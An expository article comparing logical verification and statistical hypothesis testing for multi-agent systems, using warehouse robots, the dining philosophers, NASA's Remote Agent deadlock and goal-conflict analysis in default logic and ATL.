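# Logical Verification and Statistical Hypothesis Testing in the Evaluation of Multi-Agent Systems

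## The two kinds of evaluation and the claim that each needs the other

A multi-agent system consists of several agents whose actions affect one another. An agent here is a program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of goals. Dagstuhl's *VaToMAS* (2013), the programme of a computer science seminar on verifying and testing such systems, lists web services, autonomous vehicles and e-government as applications. It adds that the agents may have private goals as well as common ones.

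Engineers evaluate multi-agent systems in two ways. In logical verification, they write a simplified description of the system and use proof or exhaustive search to establish whether it meets an exact requirement. In statistical hypothesis testing, they run the system many times and decide whether the results are compatible with an assumption about how well it performs. Logical verification can uncover faults such as two agents permanently blocking each other, but in its basic form it does not measure speed or success. Statistical testing can measure both but can miss such faults. Das and Mukherjee (2019), in *Agent-Based Decision Making for Integrated Air Defense System*, proposed that developers use both methods.

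### Two robots in a narrow aisle

Warehouses are an everyday example. *DeepFleet* (Amazon Robotics, 2025) reports that Amazon has hundreds of thousands of mobile robots in its warehouses. The paper treats the floor as a network of locations joined by permitted movements. Each robot has a position, a heading, a goal location and a load status, and it can drive forward, rotate, load or unload, or wait. Hundreds of robots following such simple rules can still produce congestion and deadlocks that nobody planned.

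A smaller version of the warehouse has two robots and one aisle. The aisle is two cells long and too narrow for the robots to pass each other, and each cell holds one robot at most. Robot A must cross from west to east, and robot B from east to west. A *run* is one execution of this system. It begins with both robots outside the aisle and ends when both have come out on the far side or when someone abandons the run. A *model* is a simplified formal description of the system that lists its states and the moves between them. Here a state need only record where each robot is, and a move takes one robot one cell forward if that cell is free. The model omits battery levels and the weight of the shelves.

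The model leaves open which agent moves first. A basic model lists both options without assigning a probability to either, and computer scientists call such an open choice *nondeterminism*. The *scheduler* is whatever decides which agent moves next. In a real warehouse, it may be a central computer or just which motor happened to start sooner.

In many runs, A crosses the aisle and leaves before B reaches it, so neither blocks the other. But if A takes the west cell and B then takes the east cell, each needs the cell the other occupies. This is a *deadlock*, a state in which every agent waits for another and none can proceed. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Müller, 2025) defines the term for any set of processes, so two robots can deadlock while the rest of the fleet keeps moving.

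Müller also goes back to four conditions that Coffman and colleagues set out in 1971, all of which a deadlock requires. In the aisle they look like this:

- Mutual exclusion: a cell admits only one robot.
- Hold and wait: each robot keeps its cell while it waits for the next one.
- No preemption: nobody lifts a robot out of the way.
- Circular wait: A waits for B while B waits for A.

Since all four conditions are necessary for deadlock, removing any one of them prevents it. If a robot must reserve the whole aisle before it enters, it never holds one cell while waiting for the other, so this deadlock cannot arise. However, a second robot heading the same way can no longer follow close behind.

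A related problem is *livelock*, in which the agents stay active but make no progress. If each robot backs out when it meets the other, and both then try again at the same moment, they may repeat this forever without either one crossing.

Robots can deadlock even when their goals are compatible, as A's and B's are, because both could cross one after the other. *Conflicting goals* are a separate problem, in which one or more agents have goals that cannot be pursued or achieved together. Das and Mukherjee describe a single agent with several goals, and take their formal treatment from *Goals in Conflict* by van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Meyer (2009). A robot with an urgent delivery and a nearly flat battery has two conflicting goals, because it cannot drive to the customer's workstation and to the charger at once. Conflict between agents would arise if A had to keep the aisle clear and B had orders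 to park in it. As *Conflicting Goals in Agent-Oriented Programming* (2016) points out, agent programming languages make it easy to give an agent many goals at once. An agent that pursues two conflicting goals together can behave in ways its programmer did not want. For example, the robot might set off for the charger, turn back for the delivery, and run out of power between the two.

### Safety and liveness

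A *property* is a precisely stated requirement that each run, or the system as a whole, either meets or fails. Leslie Lamport distinguished two classes of property in 1977, and *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) formally defined the second.

A *safety property* requires that something bad never happens, for example "no two robots ever occupy the same cell" or "the system never deadlocks". If a run violates a safety property, the bad thing happens at an identifiable point, and nothing later in the run can undo the violation. A *liveness property* requires that something good eventually happens, for example "every robot that asks for the aisle eventually crosses it". No finite part of a run can show that this property is violated, because a robot that hasn't crossed yet might still cross later. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property of runs is the combination of a safety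 property and a liveness property. For example, "both robots get across without colliding" combines "the robots never collide" with "both robots eventually get across".

Checking safety alone is risky because a system can be safe by doing nothing. Lamport's tutorial *Liveness* gives the example of an algorithm meant to prevent two processes from being in a critical section at the same time, which trivially succeeds if no process ever enters. Similarly, warehouse robots that never leave their chargers never collide. The two polite robots from above are a less trivial example, since they never collide or deadlock, and only checking the liveness property reveals their failure. The term "deadlock freedom" can be misleading here, because in work on mutual exclusion it often means a liveness requirement that whenever some process is trying to enter, some process eventually does. Lamport calls this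 usage confusing because the requirement also rules out livelock.

"Eventually" also sets no time limit, so a robot that crosses after a billion years satisfies it. Adding a deadline makes the requirement a safety property, because a violation of "every robot crosses within ten minutes" is plain at the ten-minute mark. Logical verification can therefore deal with time if the model includes a clock, though Lamport thinks this is not worth the effort in most applications.

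*Model checking* is the automatic form of logical verification. It searches all the reachable states of a model, and if it finds a run that breaks the property, the tool prints that run as a *counterexample*. For the aisle, the counterexample would be very short: A enters from the west, B enters from the east, and no further move is possible.

### What a hypothesis test measures

Performance measures are quantities, such as minutes per delivery or the share of deliveries that arrive late. *DeepFleet* uses the share of travel time that robots lose to delays caused by other robots. A trip that takes 80 seconds but would take 60 on an empty floor has a congestion delay of 25%.

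These numbers vary from run to run even when nobody changes the system. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) had agents built on language models attempt the same 500 programming tasks ten times under identical settings. One agent solved 28.8% of the tasks in its worst pass and 32.4% in its best. Someone who saw only those two passes might have thought they came from different agents. Statistical tests are meant to keep people from reading too much into such differences.

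Suppose a warehouse operator can tolerate 10% of deliveries arriving late. In 20 runs with one delivery each, 6 deliveries are late. The *null hypothesis* is the assumption being tested, here that the true late rate is 10%. The *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis, and every other assumption behind the calculation, were true. Here it is the chance of 6 or more late deliveries in 20 when the true rate is 10%, which is about 0.011. A common convention is to reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is 0.05 or less, so the operator rejects it.

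*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists 25 misreadings of such results. The p-value of 0.011 is not the probability that the late rate is 10%. It also depends on every other assumption behind the test. If all 20 runs took place on one chaotic afternoon, a small p-value may reflect the conditions that afternoon. A large p-value does not show that the null hypothesis is true, either. With 3 late deliveries the p-value would have been 0.32, but a fleet with a true late rate of 30% would have 3 or fewer late deliveries in 20 runs about one time in nine.

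A *confidence interval* gives more information than a verdict alone. It is a range that analysts compute from a sample, using a method that captures the true value at a stated rate, usually 95%. For 6 late deliveries in 20, a standard exact method gives a range from 12% to 54%, which tells the operator that the fleet is probably too slow and that 20 runs give only a rough estimate of the late rate. The 95% describes the method over many uses, since any single interval either contains the true rate or misses it. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of empirical studies, reports that readers make fewer mistakes with intervals than with significance tests, but many still overstate how certain an interval is.

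*Power* is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when that difference exists. In the example, the operator rejects the null hypothesis if 5 or more deliveries are late. If the true late rate is 30%, the operator rejects it 76% of the time. If the true rate is 20%, twice what the operator can tolerate, the operator rejects it only 37% of the time, so the fleet passes the test more often than not. More runs would raise both percentages.

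### Every run against the average over runs

Das and Mukherjee argue briefly for combining the two methods. They write that logical evaluation is the most widely used method in agent research, but that "it can not quantify the performance of the agents". They suggest using it to identify deadlocks and deal with conflicting goals, and using statistical measures for performance. They give no general argument for dividing the work this way, and they explain only what logical evaluation lacks. The claim that good statistics can hide a logical fault also needs an argument. Both claims follow from the kind of question each method is used to answer.

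A logical check covers every possible run of the model and gives a one-in-a-million run the same weight as a common one. A hypothesis test concerns an average or a rate over runs drawn from one distribution, so each kind of run counts in proportion to how often it occurs. For example, the aisle could have three versions. In the first, the robots reserve the whole aisle and both get through in 60 seconds. In the second, a fault in the reservation software lets both robots in once in 1,000 runs, and staff clear the blockage after 600 seconds. In the third, the reservations work, but the robots move at a quarter of their normal speed.

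| Version of the aisle | Can any run deadlock? | Mean time until both robots are through |
|---|---|---|
| Working reservations | No | 60 seconds |
| Faulty once in 1,000 runs | Yes | 60.5 seconds |
| Working reservations, quarter speed | No | 240 seconds |

The fault reverses the logical answer but adds only about half a second to the mean (0.999 × 60 + 0.001 × 600 = 60.54). Quartering the speed quadruples the mean but does not change the logical answer, because the model's states and moves stay the same.

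Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, drew the same distinction formally. They compared a service provider's guarantee that the mean response time within each run is below one second with a guarantee that the mean over all runs is below one second. A system with a few very slow runs violates the first guarantee but meets the second if those runs are rare enough. The first is a requirement on individual runs, while the second is a hyperproperty, their term for a requirement on the whole set of runs a system can produce. The blog essay *Hypermodeling Hyperproperties* gives a simpler example, in which one slow run is enough to show that a system violates a limit on the maximum response time but is only an outlier when the limit is on the average.

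Calling an outcome "rare enough" assumes knowledge of how often each run occurs, which a basic model does not include. A test estimates these frequencies by sampling, so its answer depends on the conditions during sampling. For example, twenty runs on a quiet Tuesday estimate the late rate for quiet Tuesdays. The logical answer covers every order of moves that the model allows, whether the day is quiet or busy.

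Recent engineering work treats the two questions separately. *No Need to Stop the Fleet* (2026) deals with robots that escape from a "dead zone" around a trouble spot while the rest of the fleet keeps working. Part of the proof that they cannot collide is arithmetic. If an escaping robot strays at most 4 cells from its planned position, two robots in the same cell must have had planned positions at most 8 cells apart, so a planned separation of 9 cells prevents them from sharing a cell in any run. Larger dead zones require larger separations, which limit how many robots can work on the floor. The proof does not show how much throughput the fleet loses, so the paper analyzes that separately.

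The claim applies to the basic forms of the two methods, not to logic and statistics in general. In these forms, verification uses a model without probabilities, and hypothesis testing measures average performance. Some methods combine the two approaches. Probabilistic model checking uses a model with probabilities to compute how likely a property is to hold, and statistical model checking estimates or tests that probability from sampled runs.

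## Checking a model for deadlocks

The two robots in the aisle blocked each other directly, but a deadlock can also involve a longer chain of agents, each waiting for the next. The standard example is the dining philosophers problem. Edsger Dijkstra devised it in 1965, and Loyola Marymount University's *Dining Philosophers* credits Tony Hoare with the present wording. In Dijkstra's account, *Hierarchical Ordering of Sequential Processes*, five philosophers alternate between thinking and eating spaghetti at a shared table. Eating takes two forks, and each fork lies between two neighbours who both need it.

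In the simplest program, each philosopher takes the left fork, then the right one, eats, and puts both back. Dijkstra rejected this program because if all five get hungry at once, each takes the left fork, and then nobody can ever get the right one. He called this the "deadly embrace".

### Searching all 82 states

The philosophers are the agents here, and the letters A to E will do for names. B sits to the right of A, C to the right of B, and so on round to A, who sits to the right of E. The model records only how many forks each agent holds. For example, 12010 is the state in which A and D each hold their left fork, B holds two forks and is eating, and C and E hold none. There are three kinds of move:

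- An agent with 0 forks takes its left fork, if the left-hand neighbour isn't eating.
- An agent with 1 fork takes its right fork, if the right-hand neighbour holds 0.
- An agent with 2 forks puts both down. Nothing can prevent this move.

Five digits with three possible values give 243 combinations, but most of them can't occur. A's right fork is also B's left fork, so if A holds 2 forks, B must hold 0. The same applies to every other pair of neighbours, which leaves 82 combinations. The system can reach all of them by having every agent that is due to hold a fork take its left one first, and then having those due to hold two take their right.

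A model checker finds these states by searching outwards from the start, 00000. It lists every state one move away, then every new state one move beyond those, and records each state it finds so that it never explores one twice.

| Moves from the start | New states found |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 15 |
| 3 | 25 |
| 4 | 25 |
| 5 | 11 |
| 6 | 0 |

The search is complete when a round adds no new states. It also covers infinitely long runs, because they too visit only these 82 states.

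At each state the checker tests whether any agent can move, and in exactly one state, 11111, none can. It is easy to confirm this by hand. An agent with 2 forks can always put them down, so a deadlock can't contain a 2. If nobody is eating, any agent with 0 forks can take its left one, so a deadlock can't contain a 0 either. The counterexample has five steps:

00000 → 10000 → 11000 → 11100 → 11110 → 11111

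No shorter sequence of moves leads to this deadlock, since each move adds at most one fork. The agents could also have reached it by taking their left forks in any of 119 other orders. How often real runs deadlock this way depends on the scheduler.

The repair is to reverse the order in which one agent takes its forks. Agent A uses forks 1 and 2, B uses 2 and 3, C uses 3 and 4, D uses 4 and 5, and E uses 5 and 1. In the original program, A to D take their lower-numbered fork first, but E takes fork 5 first. In the repaired program, E takes fork 1 first, so every agent starts with its lower-numbered fork. Some agent can then always move. When any forks are in use, the agent holding the highest-numbered one can put down its forks if it has both. If it has only one, the fork it still needs has a higher number and must be free. Of the four conditions for deadlock described above, the reversal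 removes circular wait. A new search of the repaired model finds 70 reachable states and no deadlock.

### Temporal logic, starvation and fairness

Model checkers need the property in a formal language, usually a *temporal logic*, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. Two of them are enough here: □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually". The absence of deadlock is then

□ (some agent can move)

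and the requirement that every hungry agent eventually eats is, for each agent *i*,

□ (hungry*ᵢ* → ◇ eats*ᵢ*)

The arrow means "if … then", so the second formula requires that whenever agent *i* is hungry, it eats at that moment or later. The small model has no thinking phase, so an agent counts as hungry whenever it holds fewer than two forks. The first formula is a safety property and the second a liveness property.

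The repaired table satisfies the first formula but not the second. Suppose A takes both forks, eats, puts them down, and repeats this forever while nobody else gets a turn. Some agent can always move, but B to E never eat, which is called *starvation*. Since the second formula is a liveness property, the checker prints a path that leads into a loop instead of a finite list of steps. Here the path is 00000 → 10000 → 20000 → 00000.

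A *fairness assumption* excludes from the check certain runs that arguably no sensible scheduler would produce. Under *weak fairness*, a move that stays possible from some point onwards must eventually happen. This rules out the loop above, because C could have taken its left fork at any time. However, B can still starve even if everyone else gets a turn, because it needs fork 2, and taking that fork becomes impossible for a while each time A eats. Under *strong fairness*, a move that becomes possible again and again must eventually happen, and with this assumption every agent in the repaired model does eat. Only agents that are about to eat take fork 5, so they always put it back, and anyone waiting for it eventually gets it. Whoever holds fork 4 therefore also finishes eventually, and the same reasoning works all the way down to fork 1.

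Fairness doesn't fix every design. It doesn't help the original program, because no move is possible in 11111. In Dijkstra's own solution, a hungry philosopher holds nothing and picks up both forks together once neither neighbour is eating. Dijkstra pointed out that this can't deadlock, but that two neighbours can starve the philosopher between them. If A and C overlap their meals so that one of them is always eating, B can never eat. Even strong fairness doesn't prevent this, because it only protects moves that are sometimes possible. Dijkstra thought people were unlikely to accept such a solution and suggested adding a "very hungry" state, though this would complicate the analysis.

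A deadlock check can also miss livelock. Suppose an agent may put its left fork back when the right one is taken. Then 11111 isn't a deadlock, because any agent can put its fork back. But A could put its fork back and pick it up again before E reaches for it, then B could do the same, and so on round the table. After ten moves, every agent has moved, none has eaten, and the system is back at 11111. Weak fairness allows this cycle to repeat forever, because each fork is free only for a moment at a time. Strong fairness rules it out. Whether a livelock check passes can therefore depend on which fairness assumption the engineer chose, and the result applies to the real system only if its scheduler is that fair.

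### State explosion

An exhaustive search is easy with 82 states. Unfortunately, the number grows quickly with the number of agents:

| Agents | Reachable states |
|---|---|
| 5 | 82 |
| 10 | 6,726 |
| 20 | 45,239,074 |
| 40 | about 2,000,000,000,000,000 |

In the original model, each state count is twice the previous one plus the one before that (14 states for three agents, 34 for four, 82 for five), so every extra agent multiplies the total by about 2.4. At two bits per agent, a list of the states takes about 226 megabytes for 20 agents and would take about 20 petabytes for 40. This growth is called *state explosion*. *Model checking agent programming languages* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2011) reports the same exponential growth when agents were added to small auction and task-sharing programs.

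*Symbolic search* represents a whole set of states by a formula instead of listing them one at a time. The formula is usually stored as a compact graph called a binary decision diagram. For example, 20 copies of the rule "if this agent holds 2 forks, its right-hand neighbour holds 0" describe all 45 million states of the 20-agent table. Not every system has such a short description. The size of the diagram can depend heavily on the order in which the tool considers the variables, and Dennis and colleagues warn that even these structures are huge for realistic systems.

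*Partial-order reduction* saves work when the order of some moves makes no difference. If A and C each take their left fork, the result is the same whichever goes first, so the checker needs to follow only one order. All 120 routes to the deadlock differ only in this way, so following one is enough to find it. But the checker must first work out which moves are independent, and it may skip only orders that are irrelevant to the property. For the property "A always picks up a fork before C does", skipping one of the two orders could give the wrong answer. The method saves little when agents constantly affect one another.

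*Abstraction* leaves details out of the model, or merges states that differ only in those details. *Automated Verification of Multi-Agent Programs*, by Bordini, Dennis and colleagues, treats each round of an agent's reasoning as a single step. In one example, this shrank the search from 11,080 states and about seven minutes to 11 states and four seconds, but users had to make sure that their properties didn't depend on anything that happens in the middle of a round. An abstraction that leaves out too much can hide a real fault. If it allows steps that the real system can't take, it can also produce false counterexamples, so someone has to check each counterexample against the program.

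Very regular systems allow much larger savings. In *Hierarchical compression for model−checking CSP*, Roscoe, Gardiner and colleagues (1995) showed how to check 10²⁰ dining philosophers for deadlock. Their technique builds the system up in stages and replaces each part with an equivalent one that has fewer states, which helps only if the parts do shrink. A proof can avoid the search altogether. The argument about numbered forks is one example, and it does not depend on there being five agents. Taha, Wolff and Ye (2020) also took the proof approach in *Philosophers may Dine*, using a proof assistant to extend a theory of communicating processes that, unlike model checkers, isn't limited to finite sets of events. However, such proofs usually need an expert to guide them.

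### SPIN and the spacecraft

SPIN, which Gerard Holzmann and others began developing at Bell Labs in 1980, is among the best-known model checkers. Users describe the system as a set of processes in a modelling language called PROMELA and write properties in temporal logic, with [] for □ and <> for ◇. SPIN then turns the *negation* of the property into a small automaton that accepts exactly the runs that break it. It combines this automaton with the model and searches for a run that the model allows and the automaton accepts. If there is none, the model meets the property.

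Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, used SPIN on part of the Remote Agent, a program that NASA built to control a spacecraft without instructions from the ground. The part they checked runs many tasks at once. A task may rely on some condition, such as a device staying on, and a monitoring process has to notice if the condition breaks. One of the properties was

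[] (property_broken → <> tasks_informed)

which has the same form as the formula for hungry philosophers. In 1997 the team found five errors, four of them caused by processes interleaving in unexpected ways. The searches covered between 3,000 and 200,000 states and took between half a second and 20 seconds.

In one counterexample, the monitoring process checks for new events, finds none, and prepares to sleep. An event arrives after the check but before the process is asleep, so the process misses it and sleeps anyway. The fix was to prevent anything from interrupting the process between the check and the sleep.

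In May 1999 the Remote Agent took control of the Deep Space 1 spacecraft, and it deadlocked within a day. The cause was the same mistake, in another part of the program that was written after the SPIN study ended. This time two processes were each waiting for an event that only the other could produce. More than 300 hours of system-level testing had not revealed the fault. Nicola Muscettola of NASA told the journalist John McHale that the team had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth without seeing it.

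Havelund's group then tried to find the error over a weekend without being told what it was. Some members picked out about 700 suspicious lines of code by eye, and the others modelled those lines and found the deadlock with the model checker. However, the group already knew that the failure involved communication between two processes, and some members recognised the pattern from 1997. The exercise is therefore weaker evidence than the original study for the claim that a team could have found the fault without prior knowledge.

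Most of the work was manual. Writing the 1997 model took about 12 person-weeks because the team had to condense roughly 3,000 lines of code into 500 lines of PROMELA. They did most of this by judgement, without proving that the shorter version kept every error. Every error they found in the model was also in the program, but they acknowledged that the model might have omitted others.

### Knowledge, strategy and beliefs

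SPIN treats an agent like any other process. MCMAS, a symbolic model checker that Alessio Lomuscio, Franco Raimondi and colleagues built for multi-agent systems, can also check what agents know and what they can bring about. Here, an agent knows a fact if the fact is true in every reachable state that looks the same to that agent as the current one.

Suppose each philosopher can see only its own forks. If A holds two, it knows that B holds none, because B holds none in every state where A holds two. If A holds one, it doesn't know whether its right fork is free. A holds one fork in 29 of the 82 states, and its right fork is free in 12 of those 29.

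Strategic properties describe what a group of agents can guarantee no matter what the others do. If agents may choose to wait, A alone can't guarantee that it will eat, because B could pick up the fork between them and keep it. A, B and E together can guarantee that A eats, provided the scheduler gives A its turns.

Dennis, Fisher and their colleagues work on another kind of program, written in *belief-desire-intention* languages. An agent in such a language has beliefs about the world, desires (its long-term goals) and intentions (the goals it is currently acting on). Their tool, AJPF, checks the agent program itself, so nobody has to rewrite it by hand in a language like PROMELA. It extends temporal logic with operators such as **B** for belief and **G** for goals. They proved, for example, that a cruise-control agent accelerates only when it believes it is a safe distance from the car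 in front.

In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013), Dennis, Fisher and colleagues applied the tool to satellites that fly in formation. A leader agent assigns positions in a line to four other agents and waits for each to report that it is in place. The property was that if every agent given a position eventually reports back, then

◇ **B**_leader (the satellites are in line)

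The check passed after 1,381 states and took 18 minutes and 6 seconds on a laptop.

The "if" in that property matters because the team didn't model all five agents together. They checked the leader against every combination of reports it might receive, and separately checked that a follower reports back if its planning and manoeuvring succeed. The follower check took 472 states and about three and a half minutes. Logical deduction can then combine the two results. Checking one agent at a time is another remedy for state explosion, but each assumption about the rest of the system then needs separate support. The team also left thruster failures out of the leader's check to save time. A check of one satellite that included them took 16,609 states and almost 79 minutes.

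A search through few states can still take a long time. In 2011, Dennis and colleagues compared AJPF directly with an earlier SPIN model on a program in which one robot collects rubbish and another burns it. To check the same property, SPIN needed 333,413 states and 65 seconds, while AJPF needed only 23,655 states but took nine hours. AJPF was slower because each of its steps executes a large amount of Java code inside a slow virtual machine.

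Still, the model checker found cases in the satellite programs that simulation and trials on physical test hardware had missed. In one case, a thruster was reported broken again after the agent had fixed it. The programmers added new plans to the agent to handle these cases.

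## Checking for conflicting goals

A system can pass a deadlock check and still have goals that no run can achieve together. Engineers look for such conflicts in different ways, depending on where the conflict lies:

- **Contradiction.** One goal rules out another by its meaning. For example, a robot has the goal that the loading door is open and the goal that it is closed.
- **Interference.** The goals are compatible, but the plans for them use up the same resource or undo each other's effects.
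- **Conflict between agents.** Each agent could achieve its own goal, but they can't all succeed, or can't succeed unless the others cooperate.

### Contradictory goals

The simplest policy is to forbid contradictions within an agent's list of goals. In classical logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, so a robot with the goals "door open" and "door closed" would also have every other goal, including driving off the loading dock. But a ban is stricter than necessary, because an agent can pursue goals at different times. The robot may need the door open to bring in a pallet and closed afterwards to keep out the cold.

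A robot's list of goals might be "door open", "lights on" and "door closed". One definition counts something as a goal only if it follows from a single item on the list. This avoids the absurd conclusions that follow from combining contradictory goals, but the robot then lacks the combined goal "door open and lights on", so it would never select a plan to achieve both at once. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues proposed counting something as a goal if it follows from any consistent part of the list. The robot then has the goals "door open and lights on" and "door closed and lights on", but not "door open and door closed".

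### Goal inference rules

Agents also acquire goals as circumstances change. A *goal inference rule* lets an agent derive a goal from its beliefs and from the goals it has or lacks. Das and Mukherjee use such rules for a radar agent. Here is a set for a delivery robot:

1. If the battery is low and the robot doesn't have the goal *deliver*, it may adopt *recharge*.
2. If an order is waiting and the robot doesn't have the goal *recharge*, it may adopt *deliver*.
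3. If it has the goal *recharge*, it may adopt *dock* (be at the charging dock).
4. If it has the goal *deliver*, it may adopt *fetch* (have the parcel on board).
5. It may always adopt *log* (record its position).

Van Riemsdijk and colleagues translate such rules into *default logic*, a logic for conclusions that hold unless something contradicts them. A default rule has the form

a : b₁, …, bₙ / c

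and means "if a is established, and each b is consistent with everything concluded, conclude c". The translation keeps only the rules whose belief conditions are true. Any goal the agent must have goes before the colon. Any goal it must lack goes after the colon with a "not" sign (¬), next to the new goal itself. If the battery is low and an order is waiting, the five rules become the following, where ⊤ means that nothing has to be established first:

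1. ⊤ : ¬deliver, recharge / recharge
2. ⊤ : ¬recharge, deliver / deliver
3. recharge : dock / dock
4. deliver : fetch / fetch
5. ⊤ : log / log

An *extension* is a set of conclusions that the rules can build up from nothing, to which no applicable rule can add anything, and which contradicts none of the assumptions made on the way. If the robot applies rule 1, it gets *recharge*. Rule 2 then no longer applies, because it assumes ¬recharge. Rule 3 adds *dock*, rule 5 adds *log*, and rule 4 doesn't apply without *deliver*. Starting with rule 2 instead leads to the other extension, so the two are

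{recharge, dock, log} and {deliver, fetch, log}.

The set of all five goals is not an extension. Because it contains both *recharge* and *deliver*, neither rule 1 nor rule 2 applies, so no rule can produce either goal.

Five goals form ten pairs, six of which occur together in an extension. The four excluded pairs are recharge–deliver, recharge–fetch, dock–deliver and dock–fetch. The programmer wrote down only the first of these conflicts, and the others follow from the rules. Excluding dock–fetch may be a mistake, since a robot can presumably charge with a parcel on board. The rules exclude this pair because they give the robot no reason to dock except to recharge.

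The same analysis can expose rules that defeat themselves. Suppose one rule lets the robot adopt *fetch* if it lacks *dock*, and another lets it adopt *dock* if it has *fetch*. Applying the first rule triggers the second, which adds *dock*, so the first rule's condition no longer holds. These two rules have no extension, so the programmer has to rewrite them.

An extension describes which goals fit together at one moment, but this isn't quite enough for a running agent. Suppose the robot adopts *recharge* and sets off for the dock. Its battery is still low and the order is still waiting, so the rules still permit the extension with *deliver*. If the robot now adds a delivery plan, it will be pursuing both goals at once. One remedy is to treat the goals of the robot's current plans as established facts. With *recharge* as a fact, rule 2 can't apply, and only the first extension remains.

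The analysis depends entirely on what the programmer wrote. Without the "doesn't have" conditions in rules 1 and 2, the only extension contains all five goals, so the check finds no conflict, even though the real robot can't be in two places at once.

Not every conflict is a fault. The programmer wanted this robot to choose between charging and delivering. Default logic doesn't rank the two extensions, so someone still has to decide, for example, that charging comes first when the battery is below 15%. *Conflicting Goals in Agent-Oriented Programming* therefore covers both how to specify conflicts and how to handle them while the agent is running.

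### Plans that interfere

Some conflicts appear only in the agents' plans. *A Formal Framework for Reasoning about Goal Interactions* (Winikoff, 2011) describes agent platforms as "surprisingly naive" in this respect, even though many let programmers write goals explicitly.

An agent program often contains several plans for one goal, and a plan may have subgoals with plans of their own. A *plan summary* condenses this tree into what the goal will definitely require or change, and what it might require or change depending on the choice of plan. Battery charge is easy to summarize. A plan uses the sum of the charge its steps use. Among alternative plans for the same goal, the one that uses the least charge gives the definite requirement, and the one that uses the most gives the possible requirement.

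Suppose a robot uses 10% of a full charge to fetch a parcel, and 20% to drive it to the customer by the short route or 35% by the long one. The delivery then uses between 30% and 45%. The robot also has to scan some shelves, which uses 25% for a quick scan or 50% for a thorough one. Together the two goals use between 55% and 95%.

| Charge available | Can the robot achieve both goals without recharging? |
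|---|---|
| 100% | Yes, with any choice of plans |
| 70% | Only with a quick scan, by either route |
| 50% | No |

Effects are harder to check because their order matters. Suppose a robot has to photograph a high shelf and test its balance. For theYphotograph, it raises its mast and then takes the picture. For the balance test, it lowers the mast and then takes a reading. If it works on both goals at once, the four steps can occur in six different orders, but only two of them work, those in which the robot finishes one job before starting the other. In the other four, it takes its picture with the mast down or its reading with the mast up. The goals "have a picture" and "have a reading" are consistent, so a check for contradictions between them would miss this conflict.

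*Detecting & Avoiding Interference Between Goals in Intelligent Agents* (Thangarajah, Padgham and Winikoff, 2003) uses summaries to prevent this kind of failure. The agents keep track of conditions that a later step needs, such as "mast raised", and postpone steps that would undo them. The robot therefore achieves both goals, though with some delay.

The method can only use effects that appear in the plan descriptions. If nobody recorded that raising the mast also blocks the ceiling sensor, the summary will omit it. An agent may also wait because of a possible conflict that the plan eventually chosen would have avoided. In the worst case, the summaries grow exponentially with the number of goals and plans.

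### What one robot can force

With several agents, the simplest check is whether any run achieves all their goals. In the earlier example, no run does, because one robot must keep the aisle clear and another must park in it. If a run does achieve all the goals, engineers may also need to know which agents must cooperate to produce it.

Yadav and Thangarajah (2016), in *Checking the Conformance of Requirements in Agent Designs Using ATL*, compare an agent system's design with a required sequence of steps, such as announcing an auction, taking part, identifying the winner and announcing the result. By their definition, a design conforms if at least one possible run contains the required steps in the right order, even if other runs do not.

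*Alternating-time temporal logic* (ATL) can also express stronger requirements, such as the strategic properties that MCMAS checks. The formula ⟨⟨G⟩⟩φ means that the group of agents G can guarantee φ, whatever the other agents do. In the models used for ATL, all agents choose their actions at the same time, and these choices together determine the next state.

For example, take an aisle with a single cell. Robots A and B wait at opposite ends, and in each round each of them either goes or waits:

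| | B goes | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes** | They meet and both back out | A crosses |
| **A waits** | B crosses | Nothing changes |

Once one robot has crossed, it is out of the way, and the other crosses as soon as it goes. The formula

⟨⟨A, B⟩⟩ ◇ (both are across)

is true, because A can go in the first round and B in the second. For a group that includes every agent, the formula only requires that a suitable run exists. But

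⟨⟨A⟩⟩ ◇ (A is across)

is false. Whatever A does, B's moves might match A's in every round, going when A goes and waiting when A waits, and then neither ever crosses. B can't force its own crossing either, for the same reason.

This "no" is a worst-case answer. If A tosses a fair coin each round and B can't see the result, B matches it only half the time. The chance that they are still stuck after ten rounds is at most 1 in 1,024, and A eventually crosses with probability 1. Basic ATL doesn't count this as forcing, because an endless series of matches remains possible.

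How hard these checks are depends on what the agents can see and remember. If A can't tell two situations apart, its strategy must use the same move in both. Suppose B has parked in the left or the right half of a junction, and A, approaching from around a corner, can't see which. A could pass safely if it knew where B was, but neither side is safe in both cases.

*Towards the Combination of Model Checking and Runtime Verification on Multi-Agent Systems* (Ferrando and Malvone, 2022) lists the known results on how hard it is to check ATL formulas. When every agent sees the whole state, checking time grows polynomially with the size of the model. When agents see part of the state and remember nothing, checking can be much harder, but an algorithm can still do it. When they see part of the state and remember everything they have seen, the problem is *undecidable*, meaning no algorithm can give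 the right answer for every model. Many real systems are of this last type, such as warehouse robots, which have limited sensors and a memory.

Ferrando and Malvone therefore apply the model checker only to parts of the model in which the agents see everything, and monitor the remaining requirements while the system runs. An observed success shows that all the agents together can achieve the goal, but not that a smaller group could or that the next run will succeed.

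### Rational verification

Requiring an agent to meet its specification however the others move includes moves that would be foolish for the agents making them. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026) contrasts an elevator, which should cope with anything a child does to it, with a self-driving car. It may be too cautious to require the car to meet its specification even if everyone else on the road is trying to make it fail.

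*Rational verification* instead assumes that the agents act on their preferences. Wooldridge, Gutierrez and colleagues (2016) define it in *Rational Verification* as establishing whether a temporal logic formula holds in some or all *equilibria* of a system. These are usually *Nash equilibria*. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each agent, in which no agent could do better by changing only its own strategy.

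In the one-cell aisle, suppose each robot prefers any run in which it crosses to any run in which it doesn't. One Nash equilibrium is for A to go at once and for B to wait one round and then go. Both robots cross, so neither can gain by changing its strategy.

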